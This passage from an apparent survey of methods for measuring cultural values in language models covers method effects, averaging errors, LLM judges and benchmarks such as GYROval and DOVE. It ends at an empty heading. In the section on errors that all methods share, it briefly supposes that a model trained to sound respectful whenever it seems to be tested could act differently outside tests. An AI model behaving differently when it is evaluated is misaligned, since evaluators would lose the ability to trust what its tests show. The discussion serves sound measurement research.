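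In a study of 57 people cited by Campbell and Fiske, attitudes towards the boss in interviews barely correlated (−0.10) with attitudes towards the boss on a checklist of descriptive traits. Within the interviews, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which could have been taken as evidence of a general attitude to authority if interviews had been the only method. Method effects were large in most of the studies Campbell and Fiske collected. Among schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

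Tests of AI have similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks, or standard tests of ability and safety, ranked 53 models. Benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more than benchmarks of the same concept. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlated weakly, while benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same ability. Two safety benchmarks may correlate weakly even if both are sound, because developers often define concepts loosely and may use the same name for different things.

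This kind of table requires many models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, estimates that about 50 models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so 50 models provide fewer than 50 independent cases.

Correlations also don't measure absolute levels. If every method made every model look 10 points more individualist than it is, the correlations would stay the same. This error wouldn't affect a comparison of two models, but it could mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a model is closer to Egyptians or Americans.

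### When averaging helps

If several methods measure the same value on the same scale, averaging their scores can reduce the error. How much depends on how far the methods make the same errors. Suppose there are k methods, each with an error variance of s² (the average squared size of its random error), and that the errors of any two methods have a correlation of r. The variance of the summed errors is made up of k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

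error variance of the average = s² × [1 + (k − 1)r] ÷ k

The table shows the result as a multiple of s².

| Methods averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Averaging three methods with independent errors cuts the variance to a third, which makes the typical error 42% smaller. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error shrinks by only 14%, and adding more methods can never bring the variance below 60% of a single method's variance. Three methods with an error correlation of 0.3 give a more accurate average than ten with a correlation of 0.6, so it is worth looking for methods that differ.

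By the same arithmetic, repeating a question adds little when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Didenko and colleagues gave most models each scenario 30 times, collecting more than 6,700 responses per model. Repeated answers to the same scenario had a median correlation of 0.985. With k = 30 and r = 0.985, the formula shows that 30 repeats provided little more information than a single response, so each model's full set was equivalent to about 230 independent responses.

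The formula applies only when all the methods are equally accurate. If two methods have an error variance of 1 and a third has a variance of 10, and their errors are independent, the average has an error variance of (1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 9 = 1.33, which is worse than using either of the good methods alone. Researchers therefore need rules for deciding which scores to merge.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the methods share. If English prompts move a model 0.5 points towards self-expression in all three methods, their average is also off by 0.5 points. Adding methods with the same bias only narrows the margin of error around the wrong position.

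### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose a model answers on a questionnaire that more respect for authority would be a bad thing, but follows a manager's dubious order when it runs an office inbox. This mismatch has at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different test.

One or both methods may be wrong. The model may have misread the rating scale, or failed to notice that the manager's order was dubious. Researchers can check this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the sequence of the options or the manager's name, and by having people rescore a sample of the responses. If the disagreement disappears, it came from the method.

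Random error can also make two good methods appear to disagree. If each measure's errors are independent, the highest correlation that researchers can expect between them is

√(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

In Contreras's study, people rated how models behaved, and the reliability of the average ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait. Even a perfect questionnaire could therefore correlate with these ratings at only about 0.55 to 0.78. Researchers should judge a correlation of 0.40 against that limit rather than against 1.

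The two methods may instead measure different constructs. The questionnaire asks what would be good for society, while the inbox test may mainly measure how readily the model follows instructions. Researchers can check this by looking at what else each score correlates with. If the inbox score correlates more strongly with obedience to harmless formatting instructions than with other measures of respect for authority, it probably measures instruction-following.

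Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to measure social bias, correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark, so their readers may be looking at a measure of reasoning rather than bias.

Finally, the model's behaviour may really vary with the situation. It might defer to managers but not to parents or governments, in which case neither method is wrong. Testing this requires varying the situation and the method separately, for example by using both a questionnaire and behavioural tests to study offices and families. If the model defers more in offices with both methods, the variation is probably real. If the two methods still disagree about offices, the setting doesn't explain the disagreement.

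Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), takes the more radical view that a model has no fixed answers for a researcher to find, because the prompt helps to create each answer. If so, "the model's respect for authority" may not refer to any single thing. Researchers can test how far this is true by comparing how very different methods rank the same models. If answers depended entirely on the prompt, the rankings would have no reason to agree. The more they agree, the more the answers must depend on something about each model that stays the same across methods.

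### Errors that all the methods share

The strongest objection to using several methods is that their errors are unlikely to be independent. With people, researchers can at least use different observers. In some of the best data Campbell and Fiske had, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated their own personalities, and teammates who had lived with them for six days rated them too. For assertiveness, the self-ratings and the teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46.

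The same language model fills in the questionnaire, writes the essay and takes the action. A single LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's text) may score both the essay and the action, and a single model may have written all the test items. These are sources of shared-method error, which is error that several measurements have in common because they use the same format, judge or wording.

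The developer may also have trained the model to sound respectful whenever it seems to be taking a test. All three methods would then indicate that it respects authority. They might even distinguish respect from thrift, because the training targeted only respect. The table of correlations could look just as it would if the models held these values.

Part of this objection would apply equally to people. A person who fills in a questionnaire and then acts is also a single source, but that isn't a problem, because the researcher wants to measure what the person brings to both tasks. The problem is anything else that the model brings to every task, such as response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found in behavioural tasks as well as on rating scales. In a choice between two lotteries, a model may favour the option labelled B whether or not it is the riskier one. Replacing ratings with choices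 therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, but researchers can detect this bias by swapping the labels on half of the choices.

Measuring a second value helps detect errors that affect all values alike. Suppose that an LLM judge scores both the open-ended probe and the behavioural test in the invented table, and gives fluent models higher marks on everything. If fluency accounts for 30% of the variation in each score, the correlation between the two measures of authority rises from 0.56 to 0.69, which looks like better agreement when authority is the only value measured. But the correlations between authority and thrift across the two methods also rise, from about 0.05 to 0.34, so the gap between the two kinds of correlation shrinks from about 0.50 to 0.35. Campbell and Fiske thought that this relative kind of evidence, agreement on one trait beyond what the methods share, might be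 all researchers could hope for in practice.

The gap does not reveal an error that affects only one value. If the judge scores politeness as deference, it may inflate the agreement on authority without affecting thrift. Finding such an error requires a different judge, preferably a human one. Contreras collected 2,500 responses from the 25 models to everyday prompts and had three LLM judges rate them, none of which rated models from its own provider. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the same responses. The models had also described themselves in a questionnaire.

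For responsiveness (roughly, adapting to and engaging with the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only LLM judges would have found good support for the questionnaire. Adjusting for the length and formatting of the responses did not weaken the correlation with the LLM judges' ratings.

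This is a warning more than a firm result. If responsiveness alone explained the agreement among the questionnaire, the judges and the people, the self-descriptions should correlate with people's ratings at about 0.3 or more (0.53 multiplied by 0.59, the correlation between judges and people). The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The study's other four traits showed no comparable link between self-descriptions and LLM judges.

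Researchers can reduce the errors that methods share by using human raters for part of the sample, judge models from several developers, items by several writers, and measures that need no judge, such as whether the model sent an email. These steps do not address a model that displays a value in every test because of its training. This limitation is less serious for cultural alignment because the term covers what a model expresses and does, whatever the cause. It does matter if the model acts differently outside tests, which only evidence from ordinary use can show.

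### The case for one better-built instrument

Didenko and colleagues argue instead for responding to these difficulties with a single format, which avoids the problem of merging results from different formats. They cite a study in which models' questionnaire answers were almost unrelated to their free-text replies. Their instrument, GYROval, keeps the format fixed and systematically varies the content.

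Each of its 224 scenarios describes a situation and offers two acceptable courses of action. The scenarios cover every combination of seven themes (arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work), four roles for the model (giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf and judging what someone else did) and eight facets of value. Four of the facets, such as scepticism and defiance, belong to an axis from sacred to secular values. The other four, such as autonomy and equality, belong to an axis from obedient to emancipative values. The model's score on an axis is the share of its choices that fall on the secular or emancipative side.

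Unlike a loose collection of tests, this design includes every combination, so a difference between the adviser and agent roles can't arise merely because one role had more family scenarios. Researchers can also see which changes affect the results most.

Didenko and colleagues ranked 20 models separately in each role and each theme. They also compared English with Russian, and a sampling temperature of zero with the vendors' recommended settings, using 11 of the models. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The table includes the value of W for random rankings because it depends on the number of rankings.

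| What varied | Rankings compared | Average W by chance | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All eight values are well above chance. Language and temperature hardly changed the order of the models. Roles changed it more, especially on the sacred–secular axis, where a W of 0.51 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings from two roles. Some of that instability is unavoidable because each role has its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues shuffled scenarios between roles and estimated that even perfectly stable models would reach a correlation of only about 0.56.

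The order was steadiest at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 19th to 4th on the obedient–emancipative axis. Whether the ranking counts as stable depends on the standard. Trhlik and colleagues, in a study that Didenko and colleagues discuss, obtained an average W of 0.66 for emotions and personality traits across five contexts, compared it with perfect agreement, and concluded that the rankings did not hold. Didenko and colleagues obtained 0.69 across roles with both axes combined, compared it with chance, and concluded that their rankings did hold. The models in the first study were also much more alike, which makes their order easier to disturb.

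The scores shifted mainly with the model's role and the scenario's theme. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative action 80% of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour, but 57% when they acted as an agent. Across themes, the share ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family. A test with many scenarios about judging others would make almost any model look more emancipative, so a GYROval score means little unless the reader knows the mix of scenarios used.

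Nobody has given GYROval's scenarios to people, so a score of 70% cannot show whether a model is closer to Swedes or Jordanians. Didenko and colleagues therefore rank the models but do not place them on a map of countries. They also used only one prompt template. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 20 models tested, generated the scenarios, and three experts reviewed them.

The most serious weakness is the order of the options, which was the same for every model. An automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them (91%). The second option was also slightly longer on average and more cautiously worded. A small pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the number of models and scenarios it covered is no longer on record.

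A preference for the second option could by itself produce a ranking that is stable but wrong. Suppose that model A would choose the emancipative action in 50% of scenarios if order had no effect, and model B in 60%. If A also prefers second options, and this adds 20 percentage points to its score, A scores 70% and B 60%. The preference is the same in every theme and role, so A ranks above B in all of them.

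Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test on some models with the options in both orders, which should expose this particular error. But any other habit a model has when choosing between two written options, such as preferring the more cautious wording, would cause the same problem, because it would persist across themes, roles and languages. Even in the agent role, the model only reads about a situation and picks an option. Agreement across these conditions is therefore closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity.

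Didenko and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five smaller models and found patterns associated with each choice. Inserting these patterns into four of the models as they answered reversed between 50% and 100% of the choices. This shows that the patterns influence the answers, but not that they represent values. The secular or emancipative action was usually the second option, so a pattern that means "choose the second option" could have had the same effect.

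Contreras's results show how two question formats can rank the same models differently. The study measured each of 12 tendencies, such as over-refusal and flattery, with 20 rating items and five multiple-choice scenarios. Ratings from separate runs agreed almost perfectly, but the rankings of the 25 models based on ratings were unrelated to those based on scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07. Five scenarios make a short test, so random error may have hidden some agreement. But the study could not have found this difference with rating items alone, however many it used.

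## Open-ended probes and how they are scored

An open-ended probe has no answer options, so their order, number and labels can't affect the result. It is also closer to ordinary use, since people rarely ask a chatbot to rate something from 1 to 10. But someone has to turn the reply into a number before comparing it with survey data, and this step adds errors that a questionnaire doesn't have.

### From prompt to number

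The earlier example probes respect for authority with the question of what a junior employee owes a manager who is wrong. Suppose the model writes 150 words advising the employee to raise the problem in private and then carry out the order unless it is illegal.

The prompt has already narrowed the topic to offices, so a general measure of respect for authority needs prompts from many areas of life.

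A reply's style can also affect its score. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked models for the moral of a story and measured how similar the answers were to morals written by human readers. When they prompted two leading models in the readers' own languages, the models wrote longer morals with more details from the story, and the similarity fell. This drop could come from the change in style, without any change in the models' values.

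Next, the scorer has to identify the value expressed in the text. An employee who raises the problem with the manager in private might be showing deference, by sparing the manager embarrassment, or independence, by speaking up. Concrete things are easier to identify than values. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to pick out the foods, books and songs in models' stories. A program then links each one to its entry in the open database Wikidata, so "Peking Duck" and its Chinese name count as the same dish. Some names are still ambiguous, since "lemon" can be a fruit or a film. No such database exists for values, and *MAKIEVAL* measures awareness of a culture rather than agreement with it.

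The scorer then has to decide whether "carry out the order unless it is illegal" is a 3 or a 4 on a five-point scale. Finally, the researcher needs human answers to compare with the model's, but no survey asked anyone about this employee. Researchers can score the essay on a survey's scale and compare the score with existing survey answers. This takes little work but assumes that a 4 assigned to an essay means the same as a 4 that a person chose in a survey. They can also compare the model's text with texts that people wrote on the same topic, or give people the same task.

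### Do looser formats show stronger alignment?

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, took the first route. They gave the ten questions behind the cultural map to GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1, none of which is a current model. Each model played a married, well-educated man of 52 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, and answered in four formats:

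- the original questionnaire
- the questionnaire with its scales reversed
- an open prompt that told the model to take a clear stance
- an open prompt that told it to feel free to express itself

GPT-4o converted the open answers to the survey's scales. Kabir and colleagues concluded that models align more strongly with a culture when the format constrains them less. When they prompted the models in each country's main language, the original questionnaire gave the most exact matches in only about 20% of cases.

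That 20% is 3 of 15 combinations of model and country. If the four formats were equally good, each would come first in about four of the 15. Each combination also uses ten questions, so a single answer moves the match score by ten points. The Bengali results are unreliable because, in the September 2025 version of the paper, three of the four Bengali columns repeat the English results for Bangladesh, shifted by one column, for all five models.

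The English results don't have this problem. The table shows their partial-credit scores in per cent, averaged over the five models, and the number of exact matches.

| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States | All three | Exact matches out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questionnaire | 69.2 | 72.8 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 65 |
| Reversed scales | 70.9 | 72.9 | 55.1 | 66.3 | 53 |
| Open, clear stance | 60.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 56 |
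| Open, free expression | 72.4 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 60 |

With partial credit, the open formats score two to four points higher, almost entirely because of the results for the United States. When only exact matches count, the original questionnaire scores highest. One of the two open formats had the highest partial credit in 10 of the 15 combinations, but a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 15 tosses about 15% of the time. The combinations also share models and questions, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent tosses would.

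The open prompts changed the question as well as the format. The survey asks how justifiable abortion is, while the open prompts asked for an opinion on the proposition "Abortion is always justifiable." People who would rate abortion 1 out of 10 and people who would rate it 8 can both reject that proposition. If the scorer turns such rejections into low ratings, models will look more conservative than they are. This would explain why the instruction to take a clear stance moved the models away from Germany and towards Bangladesh, although Kabir and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A fairer comparison would keep the survey's question and remove only the scale.

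Kabir and colleagues also used Hofstede's questionnaire, where the open versions changed the items' wording more. The original item asks how important it is to have pleasant people to work with. The open version asked for an opinion on the claim that this is of utmost importance "for the Germans", which tests what a model knows about Germans more than it elicits the answer a German would give. For this questionnaire, they compared the order of the six dimensions in each model's answers with the order in the country's published scores. Only 3 of the 60 English correlations were statistically significant. All three came from open prompts, but chance alone would produce about that many.

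The study shows that the format can change a model's apparent culture considerably. Llama's partial credit for the United States rose from 46.7% on the questionnaire to 77.8% when it had to take a clear stance. The study doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth. A higher alignment score isn't evidence of a better instrument, because the model may really be far from the culture it is compared with.

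### Scoring with a rubric

Other researchers write prompts for open answers from the start. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese and American models using the GLOBE framework. The framework's nine dimensions of culture come from a survey of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. A jury of several language models scored the open answers, which reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. The study found open generation more promising than closed questions.

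*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) later used the benchmark's 900 open prompts, 100 for each dimension, to test models that the researchers had trained to reflect particular countries. One prompt is about whether to pay bonuses by merit or equally. A single judge, GPT-5 Mini, scored each answer from 1 to 7 with a detailed rubric, and the researchers compared the average for each dimension with the country's GLOBE score. GLOBE also uses a scale from 1 to 7, but its scores are averages of managers' ratings, while the judge rates a model's advice, so a gap of half a point may come from this difference in method.

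They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. On the whole, these people chose the specially trained models' answers, which supports the judge's scores. But the researchers used only the 36 prompts where the judge had found the largest differences between the models. People may agree with the judge less often when the answers are more alike.

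### Learning a list of values from texts

In *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (ICML 2026), Lee, Yi and colleagues measure cultural alignment without survey scales. Their method, DOVE, compares a model's essays with texts that people in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States wrote on the same 824 topics, which include personal beliefs about death and the qualities of a good partner. The human texts are mostly blog posts, essays and forum answers.

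DOVE doesn't start from a theory such as Schwartz's. It learns its list of values, the codebook, in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 reads 10,676 documents, 9,110 by people and 1,566 by language models, and describes the author's values in short sentences, for example that the author values "appreciating small everyday wonders".
2. Software converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and groups neighbouring sentences. GPT-5.2 names each group. This gives about 1,300 codes, many of which overlap, such as "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety".
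3. GPT-4.1 nano tries to rewrite each document from its topic and its codes alone. The closer the result is to the original, the more of the relevant information the codes have kept.
4. The program splits codes that occur very often but lead to poor rewrites, and merges rare codes with their nearest neighbours. "Altruistic Helping" and "Selfless Service" became "Prosocial Service".

The program repeats the last two steps, looking for the codebook with the lowest cost:

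cost = rewriting error − 0.3 × variety of codes within a document + 0.08 × variety of codes across all documents

Variety means entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more codes. The second term lets one document express several values, and the third keeps the codebook compact. After four rounds, 213 codes remained.

Each document then gets a percentage share for every code. For example, an American blog post about death was 29% "Personal Freedom", 24% "Embracing Uncertainty" and 15% "Time Autonomy", with smaller shares for other codes. Averaging these shares over documents gives one distribution for each country and one for each model.

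To compare two distributions, picture each as piles of sand, one pile per code. The distance is the least work needed to turn the model's piles into the country's, a measure known as optimal transport. Moving a grain from code A to code B costs

(1 − how far A and B occur together in human documents) × difference in meaning

Confusing "Filial Devotion" with "Family Harmony" therefore adds less to the distance than confusing it with "Financial Security". DOVE uses an unbalanced version, which can leave part of a distribution unmatched and add a penalty instead, so a few odd documents affect the result less. The final score is (0.1 − distance) × 10, so a distance of 0.03 gives a score of 0.7.

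The averaging removes much of the diversity within a culture, although Lee and colleagues present this method as a way to capture it. If half the writers in a country wrote only about duty and half only about freedom, while a model mixed the two equally in every essay, both would have the same average distribution and the distance between them would be zero. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes the joint distribution of values as the most expressive target, because it also captures how values depend on one another. DOVE uses such dependencies only to set how much shifting weight from one value to another adds to the distance.

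### How well DOVE's scores hold up

Lee and colleagues tested DOVE and five other instruments on 12 models with 7 to 22 billion parameters. The other instruments were World Values Survey questions, GlobalOpinionQA, CDEval, NormAd and NaVAB. CDEval has two-option questions about Hofstede's dimensions, NormAd has questions about whether behaviour is acceptable under a country's etiquette, and NaVAB tests whether models side with statements attributed to a country's people and organisations. The table gives three results for each instrument, all based on correlations across the models.

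| Instrument | With detecting offensive language | With the other instruments | Similar minus different countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 0.162 | −0.098 | 0.010 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | −0.131 | −0.180 | −0.021 |
| CDEval | 0.236 | −0.144 | 0.018 |
| NormAd | 0.009 | −0.016 | −0.237 |
| NaVAB | −0.208 | 0.044 | −0.880 |
| DOVE | 0.316 | 0.060 | 0.009 |

The first column is the main argument for DOVE. Models whose essays were closer to a country's texts were somewhat better at detecting comments that its people find offensive. The correlation of 0.316 is the highest of the six but still modest. A single correlation of that size across 12 models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.75. Averaging over several datasets narrows this only a little, because the same 12 models take every test. The task is also an odd standard for values, because detecting offensive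 comments takes skill. A more capable model might both detect them better and write essays that are more like people's.

The second column shows convergent validity. DOVE's figure is 0.06, which means its scores are almost unrelated to those of the other instruments. The other five agree so little with one another that this isn't strong evidence against DOVE, but it doesn't support DOVE either.

The third column shows whether an instrument groups countries sensibly. Scores for China, Japan and South Korea should rise and fall together more than they do with scores for the United States. With DOVE, the difference is less than 0.01. A general factor that affects all four scores alike, such as how natural a model's writing is, could explain this.

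DOVE did better in an experiment with steered answers. When a larger model played someone from a given country, its score for that country rose by 5.6% on average. Its scores rose by 2.1% for culturally similar countries and fell by 5.4% for dissimilar ones. DOVE therefore responds to the cultural content of a text, at least when a prompt has made that content explicit. No other instrument showed this pattern as clearly.

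Most of the method's parts seem to matter. The correlation with detecting offensive language fell from 0.32 to 0.05 without the codebook, to 0.09 with the first, unrefined codebook, and to 0.13 with a simpler measure of distance. Replacing GPT-5.2 with weaker models as the reader lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.28 or 0.29. These comparisons use the same 12 models and tasks as the main result, so they have the same weaknesses.

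### The morals of stories

Wu and Piper asked people and models to write the morals of the same stories. They chose summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages, and used software to translate every summary into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 resulting texts, three people from the country matching the text's language wrote a moral, making 588. Seven models did the same while playing a native speaker from that country. The researchers replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked like AI output. Including the replaced morals didn't change the direction or significance of the results.

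This probe is indirect because it includes no questions about values. A reader of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, or that those with plenty should share.

Software measured how similar two morals were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. People who read the same story in different languages wrote morals with an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher for people who read it in the same language, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Because the difference between human cultures is so small, the similarity scores can't show whether a model is closer to Brazilians or to Hungarians.

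Open-ended probes can show whether models vary as much as people do. The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were closer to individual human answers than those answers were to one another. An answer near the middle of many different opinions is closer to most of them than two people's opinions are to each other, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The two models' morals also varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

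In a separate survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, readers slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's to both. If Wu and Piper had relied on preference alone, the model would have looked like an excellent representative of all 14 cultures, but readers may have preferred its morals just for their polished style.

### Checking the judge

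All these studies use a language model somewhere in the scoring. The usual check is to have people score a sample of the same texts without seeing the model's scores, and to have a second model do so as well. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two scorers give the same label, but this can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

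Suppose two judges sort 100 answers into deferential and not deferential. Each calls 10 answers deferential, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is much less reassuring than 90%. Plain kappa also ignores how far apart two scores are, so researchers should use a weighted version on a ten-point scale.

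Kabir and colleagues reviewed 200 of the open answers by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and agreed with GPT-4o's scores in 95.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o scored 100 answers with a kappa of 0.81. Agreement was good overall, but the disagreements with the human reviewers on the map's questions were mostly about God, homosexuality and abortion, so accuracy was lower on some of the topics that separate countries most. The reviewers often couldn't place a hedged answer on a ten-point scale, while GPT-4o readily gave it a number that looks more precise than the answer itself.

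Lee and colleagues checked some of DOVE's steps separately. Annotators with a background in psychology accepted 90.6% of the value sentences that GPT-5.2 had extracted, but GPT-5.2 had found all of a document's main values in only 80% of cases. They judged 77.2% of the sampled codes meaningful. The annotators only partly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.46 for the main values and 0.60 for the meaningfulness of codes. They read texts in Korean and English, so they did not check the extraction from Chinese and Japanese texts.

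Two judges can agree on most labels and still differ widely on how often people's morals express any value. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini mark which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. The two gave the same yes or no in 85.3% of cases and ranked the values similarly by frequency, but GPT-4o found no value in 35.9% of the human morals and Gemini in only 4.8%. Both found values more often in the models' morals than in people's, so that comparison is safer than either judge's absolute figures.

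A judge may also share errors with the model it scores. For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Four models, two American and two Chinese, decided which of Hofstede's dimensions each statement concerned and scored what agreeing with it implied on a scale from −2 to +2. Four people checked the links to dimensions that the models had proposed for a sample of 56 statements and confirmed 94.65% of them, but they did not check for links the models had missed.

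The same four models then argued for and against each statement and said whether they agreed. If a model misunderstands a statement, that can affect both the label and the answer. The American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions. This comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't very informative, but that selection doesn't explain why the direction matched on every dimension.

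### Balanced and evasive answers

Some open answers contain no clear position. Kabir and colleagues coded these as unclassifiable, with the value 0. Such answers made up about 5 to 7% of the open answers for Germany and the United States but none for Bangladesh. The researchers suggest that they reflect the individualism of German and American society. The Philippines, which the researchers added as a test, also had none. But German and American survey respondents did rate the importance of God, so a model that calls faith a private matter isn't answering as they did. If a program mistook the 0 for a rating, it would record an evasion as the most extreme position on the scale.

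Some of these seemingly evasive answers suggest a position. One answer was that abortion should be left to the woman, in consultation with her doctor and loved ones, which many coders would read as support for a right to abortion. This differs from a refusal to give an opinion "as an AI" and from an essay that weighs both sides and finds them equal. Only the essay could reasonably be scored at the middle of the scale.

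The handling of evasive answers can affect the score more than the choice of judge. Suppose 60 of 100 answers average 7 on a ten-point scale and the other 40 are evasive. The overall score is 7.0 if the evasive answers are left out and 6.4 if they are placed at the midpoint of 5.5. If the model's hidden position in those 40 answers could be anything from 1 to 10, the true average is between 4.6 and 8.2. Researchers can report this range and the share of answers scored alongside the score, and count balanced answers separately from refusals.

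## Behavioural tests and what counts as behaviour

In behavioural tests, the model's task can range from choosing an option in a two-sentence dilemma to running an office inbox. The table lists the common designs from most to least like a questionnaire.

| Test | What researchers observe | What they infer | What depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between written actions | The option picked | Which of two conflicting values wins | Nothing |
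| Judging or advising in a realistic task | A rating or a recommendation | What the model rewards in other people | Nothing in the test, though the same output could cost someone a job in real use |
| Playing a game with payoffs | An amount offered, sent or refused | Fairness, trust or caution | Points that the model can't spend |
| Conversing over many turns | A transcript | How the model treats someone who persists | The simulated user's next message |
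| Acting with tools | Messages sent, files changed | What the model does when it could also stop | Usually the state of a simulated computer |

Designs further down the table are closer to ordinary use, but they cost more per answer and are harder to score. Few people have done the same tasks, so researchers often can't compare the results with a human population. Games are the exception, because economists have run them with people in many countries for decades.

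### Survey questions turned into dilemmas

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns each of the ten questions behind the cultural map into dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. The researchers used half of the dilemmas to develop their method and half to test it.

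Instead of reading the model's reply, they measured the probability it gave to "A" and to "B", and randomised which letter stood for which value:

score = probability of the secular or self-expressive option ÷ combined probability of both options

Every dilemma therefore yields a score, which solves the problem of coverage, but partly by hiding refusals. If a model gives one letter 30%, the other 10%, and the remaining 60% to words that begin a refusal, its score is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The same three small models had given fewer clear answers when Dang and colleagues asked them the survey questions directly. Llama declined 10% of the questions when told to be a person from a given country and 30% when also given a detailed profile, while 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or a 6 out of 10.

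All three models gave more secular and more self-expressive answers in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire. The questionnaire may have masked this leaning, or the dilemmas may measure something else. To test whether people answer consistently across the two formats, Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese respondents the ten survey questions and three matching dilemmas per question. Their survey answers correlated well with their choices in the dilemmas on the importance of God (0.65), respect for authority (0.58) and homosexuality (0.57), and moderately on children's independence (0.41). For trust the correlation was −0.30, so people who reported more trust in others chose the trusting action less often.

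Dang and colleagues count six of the ten values as statistically significant on at least one of two tests. One of the six, trust, goes in the opposite direction from the one expected, so the human check supports only five. The failures have plausible causes. For example, people report how happy they are in the survey, while the dilemmas require a choice between happiness and duty.

This matters for the models' positions on the map, which combine all ten values. To place the models, the researchers also had to convert probabilities into survey ratings, so a score of 0.75 on a ten-point question became 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75. But a person's rating of abortion expresses the strength of their opinion, which a model's 75% probability of favouring one option doesn't measure. Nobody has placed a country on the map by giving its people the dilemmas, so the direction of a model's shift is better evidence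 than its distance from India or Denmark.

The study's main result concerns steering. Telling a model that it was born and lived in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam brought it significantly closer to that country in only 1 of 12 combinations of model and country. A profile listing the country's average survey answers helped more, but not for Llama. (The profiles contain a probable coding error. They describe the typical Mexican as "not at all happy" and the typical Dane as "not very happy", although most people in both countries tell such surveys that they are happy.)

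Dang and colleagues then combined the profile with a direct change to the model's internal activity, which worked much better. Qwen's distance from India fell from 3.59 units to 0.63. They had tuned the strength of the change to bring each model close to each country, so the short distance doesn't show that Qwen understands India. The change was also imprecise. When they used it without a profile to move a model along one axis of the map, the model moved 72 to 81% as far along the other. The two axes are also correlated across real countries (0.47), so part of this extra movement may come from how people's values combine.

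### Judging job applications

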